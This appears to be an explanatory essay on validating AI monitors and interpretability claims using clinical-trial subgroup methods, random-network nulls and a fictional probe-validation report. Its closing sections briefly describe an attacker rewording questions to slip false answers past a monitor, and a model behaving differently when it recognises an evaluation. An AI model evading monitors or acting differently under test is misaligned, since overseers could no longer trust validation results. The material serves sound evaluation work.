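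The family of comparisons includes unreported tests. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) warn in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* that extra time points, outcomes, scales and methods of testing all add comparisons, even when there is only one grouping variable. In a removal test, trying different fillers, different numbers of removal steps, or both probability and log-odds adds comparisons in the same way. A team that tries six fillers and reports only the one with the clearest result has run six times as many tests as it reports.

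A claim that a monitor meets a standard in every group needs no correction for the number of groups tested. Suppose a company will deploy a monitor only if it shows, at the 5% level, an AUROC above 0.80 in each of four groups. If the monitor's true AUROC is 0.80 or lower in one group, it can pass only if that group's test gives a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance of happening however many other groups there are. However, good monitors will often fail. One with an 80% chance of passing in each group has only about a 41% chance of passing in all four, if the tests are independent.

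### When correction hides real failures

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, but they also make real differences easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test. Suppose a team tests a monitor on 20 kinds of conversation, and the monitor fails on one of them. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting this failure at the usual 5% significance level, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers that chance to about 41%. The team could lower it further by adding groups on which it expects the monitor to work.

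Whether to act on a doubtful subgroup result depends on how much harm each mistake could do. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group estimated that giving streptokinase, the other drug in the trial, to patients it couldn't help might cause one or two deaths per thousand, while withholding both drugs from patients they could help might cause about 50. Given those estimates, it is safer to ignore a doubtful subgroup result and treat everyone. For a monitor, acting on the doubtful result may be safer, because checking one more suspicious group takes little effort and relying on a monitor that fails on that group could do a lot of harm.

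But treating uncorrected results as established does harm. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe an early trial in which aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, but later studies failed to confirm the difference. In another trial, researchers tested more than 20 patient characteristics and concluded that low-dose aspirin made surgery on the neck arteries riskier. A later trial that randomly assigned the dose suggested the opposite.

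A team can avoid both mistakes by searching for failures first and confirming them separately. It first screens all 20 groups without correction, which should produce about one false alarm besides the real failure. It then tests only the flagged groups on new inputs, correcting for the number flagged. The second step is slow in medicine, where PRAISE-2 followed its patients for a median of 33 months, but it may take an afternoon for an image classifier. Rare failures are still hard to confirm, because the team may have used every known case in the first step.

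### Fixing the groups before the results

Choosing where to divide the inputs also adds comparisons. If a researcher tries cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of confidence and reports the most significant interaction, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 12%. Trying every cut in the middle 80% of the range raises it to roughly 40%. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a breast cancer trial whose researchers searched for the cut in a genetic score that produced the largest difference between groups. Even after that search, the interaction's p-value was 0.17.

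A post hoc subgroup analysis can still determine which patients a drug is approved for. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues, 2025) discusses a lung cancer trial of the drug durvalumab. In patients with the protein PD-L1 on at least 1% of their tumour cells, the hazard ratio for death was 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77). In patients below 1%, it was 1.36 (0.79 to 2.34). The European Medicines Agency had asked for this analysis after the trial and approved the drug only for the first group. The interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.005, but the Gail-Simon test gives 0.13, so the evidence that the drug harms the second group is weak. The trial hadn't required PD-L1 testing, so many patients were missing from the comparison and the treatment groups within it were unbalanced.

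Researchers can avoid the problem by writing down how they will group the inputs before they score any explanations, as Florez-Zela did with his thirds. A dated file is better evidence of this than a sentence in the finished paper. Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani (2017), in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, cite a review of 27 analyses in which the published main outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials. Those discrepancies could be found only because the original plans were on record.

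Even when the cutoffs between groups are fixed in advance, a comparison can mislead if the treatment can move patients from one group to another. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial of intensive insulin treatment that seemed to raise mortality among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so an untreated patient had to be healthier than a treated one to leave within three days. The treated and untreated patients with short stays therefore weren't comparable.

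Confidence causes the same trouble if researchers measure it too late. Suppose they compare a prompt that asks for an immediate answer with one that asks the model to reason first, and neither affects how faithful the explanations are. Of 1,000 questions, 400 are easy, 300 are moderate and 300 are hard. Explanations pass a faithfulness test on 80% of the easy questions, 60% of the moderate ones and 40% of the hard ones. The model is uncertain on the moderate questions when it answers immediately, but confident on them when it reasons first.

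| Prompt | Confident answers | Uncertain answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.80 on 400 | 0.50 on 600 | 0.62 |
| Reason first | 0.71 on 700 | 0.40 on 300 | 0.62 |

Reasoning first seems to make explanations worse in both groups, but only because the moderate questions moved from one group to the other. Grouping the questions by confidence under a single prompt, and using those groups for both conditions, would remove the difference.

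Researchers comparing attribution methods can safely group inputs by the model's confidence on the unmodified input, but not by its score after part of the input is removed, because a better attribution lowers that score more. If they estimate confidence by sampling several answers, they should score explanations on different samples. Otherwise, the same chance variation will affect both the grouping and the outcome.

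### Judging the credibility of a subgroup claim

Sun and colleagues list eleven questions for judging whether a subgroup effect is real, four of which they added to an older set of seven. The new questions are about when the grouping variable was measured, whether the effect is independent of other subgroup effects, whether its direction was predicted, and whether it is consistent across related outcomes.

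The table applies all eleven to a claim a reader might make from Florez-Zela's results. The claim is that the gap in deletion AUC between PIE and JAAD shrinks when the detector is most confident, from 0.048 when f0 is between 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.011 when f0 is above 0.8.

| Criterion | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Grouping variable fixed before treatment | Yes, f0 comes before any removal |
| Comparison made within one study | Yes |
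| Chance unlikely by an interaction test | Weak evidence, p = 0.014 |
| Independent of other subgroup effects | Unknown, since size and lighting may differ |
| Hypothesis stated in advance | No |
| Direction predicted in advance | No |
| One of few hypotheses tested | No, five bins form ten pairs |
| Large effect | Yes, the gap falls by about three quarters |
| Consistent across studies | No other study to compare |
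| Consistent across related outcomes | Partly, the gap in average drop halves |
| Supported by indirect evidence | None cited |

The partial support from average drop is weak evidence because it comes from the same scores and starting values. Correcting the interaction for ten pairs of bins raises its p-value from 0.014 to 0.14.

With a list like this, readers must decide how many answers are enough. ICEMAN gives more guidance. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), Schandelmaier and colleagues describe how they built it from 36 candidate criteria in 150 publications, with help from nine invited experts, and tested drafts on 17 users. For a single trial, it has five questions, each with four possible answers. They ask whether researchers predicted the direction of the effect, whether earlier evidence supports it, what the interaction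 test shows, how many grouping variables the researchers tried, and whether they avoided arbitrary cutoffs.

The claim about PIE and JAAD rates poorly on all five. It is post hoc, and no earlier evidence supports it. ICEMAN labels p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 "chance a likely explanation or unclear". Florez-Zela used one grouping variable here, but the ten pairs of bins still mean multiple comparisons. His equal bins are a natural choice, but he gave no reason for them, so they get the answer "probably no or unclear". The claim therefore has very low credibility, which corresponds to less than a 25% chance that the effect is real. ICEMAN's advice in such cases is to use the overall estimate for every group.

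A surprising reversal can get a higher credibility rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients got it within an hour and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to increase them by 44% after that. The interaction's p-value was below 0.0001, and the effect changed steadily across the three groups. The researchers had published the time bands in advance and said they had predicted the direction. Schandelmaier and colleagues rated the reversal's credibility as moderate, partly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

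The criteria can also pick out effects that researchers overlooked. Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, applied ICEMAN and two other tools to four papers about one trial of a lung drug. They judged all five subgroup claims in those papers to have very low credibility. One claim, which divided patients by the dose they had reached after four weeks, had an interaction p-value of 0.99. The main paper also contained an effect that its researchers hadn't claimed. That effect had an interaction p-value of 0.0009, and Martínez-Puig and colleagues judged it moderately credible.

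Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary. Nobody knows how often highly rated claims turn out to be true, because researchers very rarely repeat subgroup analyses in new trials. AI researchers could find out for their own field by rating claims that a tool works differently on confident and uncertain inputs, then testing those claims on new inputs. A low rating doesn't show that a tool works equally well on all inputs, because Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN for claims that a difference exists and say that claims of no difference need other criteria.

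### Significant findings in a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model.

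The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. They averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components, the main patterns of variation. Then they tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive such a correction.

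A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing. That result holds up after correcting for the number of comparisons, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had computed the sentiment.

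The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers have not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the type considered fits the model poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
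- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept and report that the network uses it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons addresses only part of the first problem. To deal with much of the fourth, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random versions of itself. If B is the number of random versions, the p-value is

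(1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The researchers applied this test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words themselves and passes through random layers intact. In a third experiment, on a small model called Pythia-160m, they kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the final layers located places on a map clearly better than probes on the random versions, so the test can also confirm that a network has learned something.

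The test needs enough random networks to allow for multiple comparisons. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, one for each of BERT's layers, requires a p-value of 0.0042 or less, so no result could be significant. Correcting for 12 tests would take at least 239 random networks, and correcting for 108 would take at least 2,159.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and more data doesn't solve it. In the earlier example of two components that each copy the input, either one is enough to produce the answer, so "the first component does it" and "the second component does it" both fit the network's behaviour exactly. Neither explanation is a false positive, so a stricter threshold won't rule out either. Researchers have to run a different experiment, such as removing the components one at a time and then together,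 or report that both explanations remain possible.

Florez-Zela's correlation between deletion AUC and f0 doesn't support the conclusion that confident detections have worse explanations, and correcting for multiple tests would not catch that mistake. Researchers can also check comparisons between confidence groups by dividing inputs by the trained model's confidence and then probing random versions of the model on the same groups. Any difference between groups that also appears in the random versions must come from the inputs or the probe, since those networks have learned nothing.

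## What a validation report should state

Suppose a company runs a service in which a language model answers factual questions. A second language model, the checker, checks each answer and flags those it classifies as false. Engineers have trained a probe that does the same job using the first model's activations, at much lower cost. They must decide whether to replace the checker with the probe and, if they do, whether staff can stop reviewing the answers the probe doesn't flag. The company and its figures are fictional, but a real validation report would need the same parts.

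### The plan

Before scoring any test answers, the engineers write and date a plan.

| Decision | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claims | The probe catches more false answers than the checker, and catches over 70% of them in each confidence group |
| Population | Answers to last month's questions from users, all from one named version of the model |
| Primary metric | Share of false answers flagged, with each tool set to flag 10% of correct answers |
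| Scale | Percentage points |
| Confidence groups | Confident: the model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 or more. Uncertain: below 0.8 |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points |
| Rule for replacing the checker | A lead of at least 5 points on the service's own mix of answers, with a 95% interval above zero |
| Rule for ending staff reviews | A 95% interval entirely above 70% in each group |

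AUROC isn't the primary metric because it averages over every possible threshold, and the service will use only one. A high AUROC can hide poor performance at that threshold, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows. In one group of patients, a medical classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.91 but found only 15% of the positive cases. Its accuracy was high because fewer than one in ten cases were positive and it correctly cleared 98% of the negative ones.

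The cut is at 0.8 because the service already shows a warning on answers below that level, so users rely most on the answers above it. Comparing against a detector that flags low-probability answers would have been unfair, because grouping by confidence guarantees that such a detector misses most confident mistakes.

In this service, 80% of answers are confident and 5% of those are false, while 30% of the uncertain answers are false. Every 10,000 answers therefore include 400 confident mistakes and 600 uncertain ones. The engineers plan to collect 400 false answers in each group, so that a probe that really catches 77% of the false answers in a group has about an 89% chance of passing in that group. To collect that many, staff must check about 8,000 confident answers and 1,333 uncertain ones, without seeing what either tool flagged.

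### The results

| | Confident | Uncertain | Service's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 8,000 | 1,333 | |
| False answers | 400 | 400 | 40% confident, 60% uncertain |
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| False answers flagged by the probe (95% interval) | 58% (53 to 63) | 88% (85 to 91) | 76% (73 to 79) |
| False answers flagged by the checker | 61% | 72% | 68% |
| Probe's lead in points (95% interval) | −3 (−9 to 3) | 16 (11 to 21) | 8 (4 to 12) |
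| Correct answers flagged by the probe | 7% | 26% | 10% |

In a removal test, the row for mean confidence would give the mean starting score, f0, in each group.

The probe meets the rule for replacing the checker because it leads by 8 points on the service's mix. It fails the rule for ending staff reviews because it catches only 58% of confident mistakes, and the whole interval lies below 70%. A report that gave only the pooled figure of 76% would have shown a pass.

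The probe's lead is 19 points larger on uncertain answers than on confident ones (interval 11 to 27). This is strong evidence of an interaction but not of a reversal, because the probe's 3-point deficit on confident answers is only one standard error from zero (Gail-Simon test, p = 0.16).

The last row of the table helps explain the failure. With a single threshold, the probe flags 26% of correct uncertain answers but only 7% of correct confident ones, so it gives uncertain answers higher scores whether or not they are false. Within each group, the probe separates false answers from correct ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for confident answers and 0.90 for uncertain ones, so most of the gap in detection comes from the shared threshold.

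That suggests using a lower threshold for confident answers. On the same data, one such threshold catches 75% of the confident mistakes but raises false alarms in that group from 7% to 16%. The engineers had the idea after seeing the results, so the report has to label it as exploratory. A second table lists everything they tried.

| Analysis | Planned? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on the service's mix | Yes, primary | 8 points (4 to 12) |
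| Share flagged against 70%, two groups | Yes | Confident fails, uncertain passes |
| Difference in lead between groups | Yes | 19 points (11 to 27) |
| AUROC in each group | Yes | 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Comparison with random networks, two groups | Yes | p = 0.025 in each |
| Lead by topic, 12 topics | No | One p-value below 0.05, none after Holm's correction |
| Lower threshold for confident answers, five values tried | No | The best catches 75%, with 16% false alarms |

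Without the last two rows, a reader couldn't know that the engineers had looked at 12 topics or tried five thresholds.

### The equivalent items in CONSORT 2025

Most of the CONSORT items on planning and analysis carry over with little change.

| CONSORT 2025 item | In the report on the probe |
|---|---|
| 3: protocol and analysis plan | Where to find the dated plan |
| 10: changes after the start | The lower threshold, and why the engineers tried it |
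| 14: outcomes | Share of false answers flagged, and how the engineers compared it |
| 16a: sample size | 400 false answers per group, assuming a true rate of 77% |
| 21d: methods for additional analyses | Confidence groups (planned), topics and thresholds (not planned) |
| 26: results for each outcome | Counts, estimates and intervals |
| 28: results of additional analyses | The difference of 19 points and its interval, and the results by topic |
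| 30: limitations | Number of tests, one service, one version of the model |

For subgroup analyses, Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers to say which groups they examined, why, and how many they had planned. In the survey of surgical trials mentioned earlier, 91% of the subgroup analyses were post hoc. Hopewell and colleagues also ask researchers to report the interaction as an estimated difference with an interval, because a p-value alone doesn't show how large the difference is. The probe's p-value is below 0.00001, but the engineers couldn't tell from that whether the difference was 19 points or 2. Researchers who don't correct for multiple comparisons should say so.

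CONSORT also covers sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main analysis under different assumptions. Hopewell and colleagues cite three questions for judging one: whether it addresses the same question as the main analysis, whether it could give a different result, and which result the researchers would believe if it did. Having a second person relabel the disputed answers addresses the same question. Moving the confidence cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 addresses a slightly different one, because it changes which answers count as confident. A different result at 0.9 would therefore not contradict the result at 0.8.

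### Checks specific to interpretability

CONSORT has no item on whether a measurement reflects anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reporting procedure that addresses this. Researchers first declare the task, meaning the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They then report how much error remains in the best explanation, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with computational nulls such as random networks. Finally, they state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

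The claim about the probe is only that engineers can use the activations to predict which answers are false, whether or not the model itself uses that information.

For the null, suppose the engineers train the same kind of probe on 39 versions of the model with random weights. The best of these probes catches 44% of confident mistakes and 71% of uncertain ones, compared with 58% and 88% for the real probe. None of the 39 does as well as the real probe in either group, so p is 1/40, or 0.025, in each. The real probe therefore uses something the model learned, but much of its success could come from the wording of questions and answers. The gap between the groups is almost as large in the best random version (27 points) as in the real model (30 points), so it would be a mistake to present the gap as a discovery about how the model represents confident errors.

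The paper points out that such comparisons need not take much compute, since some nulls require a single run of the model or less. Researchers still have to choose a null that their method could fail. Randomly rotating the activations takes little compute, but it does not test an ordinary linear probe that engineers retrain afterwards, because the new probe can undo the rotation. Shuffling the labels is more useful here, because a probe that still seemed to work would point to a leak between the training and test data.

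The paper acknowledges that the procedure still lets researchers pick a task on which their favoured explanation performs best, although they have to disclose the choice. It also acknowledges that the procedure is not meant for exploratory work or for studies of whether people find an explanation useful.

### What current standards require on subgroups

The closest existing standard comes from medical diagnosis and is set out in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should justify the test's cut-off, say whether they fixed it in advance, say whether the test data resemble the patients the tool is for, and describe how severe the disease was among those who had it. Here,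 the probe corresponds to the test, a false answer to the disease, and the staff's review to the reference standard that shows who has the disease. The equivalent of severity is how confident the model was in its false answers.

On subgroups, the checklist covers "any analyses of variability in diagnostic accuracy", which researchers should separate into planned and exploratory analyses. A study with no such analyses therefore complies. In a completed copy from a study of acoustic recordings, the entries for sample size and for error and fairness analysis are blank.

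*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is stricter. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that measure how access to AI changes people's performance. Under them, researchers should name subgroups in advance, compare them with interaction terms instead of separate tests, and recruit enough participants for the planned comparisons. The significance threshold for new causal claims is 0.005 instead of 0.05. The probe's overall lead and its interaction would both meet this threshold, but a result at p = 0.03 would count only as suggestive.

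For attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It covers whether an attribution explains a logit or a probability, what replaces a missing feature, how much the result varies with sampling, and how the attribution scores on at least one faithfulness metric. A reader could use this information to spot several of the measurement problems in earlier sections. But no item covers results by confidence or by class, so a study could follow the whole checklist and still report only a pooled score.

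Broader proposals support parts of the same plan. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends registering plans in advance and breaking results down by group. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to tie their conclusions to decision criteria they set beforehand and to report sensitivity analyses.

Government bodies have only started to work on this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In a later report, NIST used statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question in three benchmarks from the results of 22 language models. Those estimates could help with subgroup comparisons because they draw on many models, so evaluators can group questions by difficulty without relying on the confidence of the model being tested.

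*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closest to addressing the question of acceptance. Ten network members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, developed it. It recommends choosing a summary statistic that fits the purpose, with average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it gives no guidance on which groups to examine or what to do when an average and a worst case disagree.

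### Overall effect or worst group

Trial guidance usually favours the overall effect. Ninomiya and colleagues developed a procedure for deciding when a subgroup result should influence Japan's lung cancer guidelines. The trial must first have succeeded overall, the grouping variable must date from before random assignment, and the interaction test must give a p-value below 0.15. A result that fails any of these conditions should in principle stay out of the guidelines. If a result meets all three, the reviewers consider whether the analysis was planned, whether other trials had consistent results, and how much the finding would matter for treatment.

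This approach is needed because chance can easily make a group look bad. Suppose a probe catches exactly 80% of false answers of every kind, and engineers test it on 20 topics with 40 false answers each. There is nearly a 60% chance that it will catch fewer than 70% in at least one topic. If the engineers switched tools for that topic, they would usually be reacting to noise. The second amlodipine trial showed that even a planned and highly significant subgroup result can mislead. Accepting a subgroup success after an overall failure also gives researchers a second chance to claim success, which is why Ninomiya and colleagues rule it out.

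Safety assurance often depends on the group with the worst results, because good performance on one group may not make up for failure on another. Users of the service rely on confident answers. Catching 88% of the false answers that already carry a warning does little for someone who believes a false answer without one. In an average, success on answers with warnings offsets failure on answers without them, although different people may be affected by each.

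The two rules also differ in who must supply the evidence. In a trial that has succeeded overall, it is whoever claims that a subgroup is different, while in a certification the developer must show that the tool works in each group. Suppose the probe catches 17 of 20 false answers about medicines. That is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. Because they are answering different questions, a trial statistician would be right to see no reason to treat medicines differently, and a certifier would be right to say that the developer hasn't yet shown a rate above 70%.

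A serious weakness of the worst-group rule is that its result depends on who chooses the groups. Almost any tool fails if there are enough small groups, and a developer can hide a failure inside a broad group that passes. The rule therefore needs groups chosen in advance for a stated reason, with enough data in each.

The overall effect is the better guide for choosing between explanation methods, if the groups are weighted for the intended use. A researcher who needs an explanation has to use some method, so doubt about one group is no reason to prefer the runner-up. The choice should change only if a reversal is large enough to matter and is confirmed by a test designed to detect reversals. For certifying a monitor, the result for the worst group is the better guide, because the company can safely keep its existing review instead.

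The fictional engineers face both situations, and the conclusions don't conflict. They should replace the checker, since the probe does better overall and the checker also misses the 70% mark on confident answers. They can end staff reviews of uncertain answers but should keep them for confident ones.

Some decisions need a combination of criteria, such as an overall lead and a limit on the loss in any group. If the company would accept losing up to 10 points on confident answers, the probe qualifies, because the interval for its lead there goes no lower than −9. If the limit were 5 points, the engineers would need more data. European drug regulators also looked beyond the overall effect when they restricted durvalumab to one group of patients after a trial that had succeeded overall. In effect, they were protecting the group with the worst result.

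### What trials cannot teach

A new version of a model can change the model's confidence on every question. Suppose an update to the company's model raises the share of its false answers that are confident from 40% to 60%. Even if the probe still catches 58% of the confident false answers and 88% of the uncertain ones, its overall rate falls from 76% to 70%. In practice, those two rates would probably change too, because the engineers trained the probe on the old model's activations.

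A validation result therefore applies to one version of the model, and the report should state which changes, including unannounced ones, require a new test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different numerical precision or settings, which can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to see in average scores. It advises evaluators to record the provider as well as the version.

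Trials also assume that patients don't arrange to fall into the group where a treatment fails. Someone trying to get a false statement past the probe might do that by rewording a question until the model answers with confidence. If the probe catches 58% of confident false answers and each attempt is independent, three attempts give about an 80% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker might do better still by finding questions that the probe always misses. An average over a group, even the worst one, therefore doesn't establish the probe's minimum performance against such a person. Estimating that minimum takes separate adversarial testing, which the network's document doesn't cover.

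The model may behave differently during a test than in normal use. The network notes that cues in a prompt can suggest to a model that it is being evaluated, and that a model may recognise this without mentioning it. If its false answers differ between the test and normal use, a larger sample won't correct the estimate. Using real questions from the service reduces this problem but may not remove it.

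The engineers found the lower threshold for confident answers by searching the test data, so its 75% detection rate is probably a little too high. AI researchers can often repeat a study immediately, so the engineers can check the rate by keeping the threshold unchanged, collecting new answers, and testing it on them once.

The new test must be large enough to give a conclusive result. If the true rate is 75%, testing another 400 confident mistakes would give only about a 60% chance of passing the 70% rule. With 800, the chance would be about 90%.
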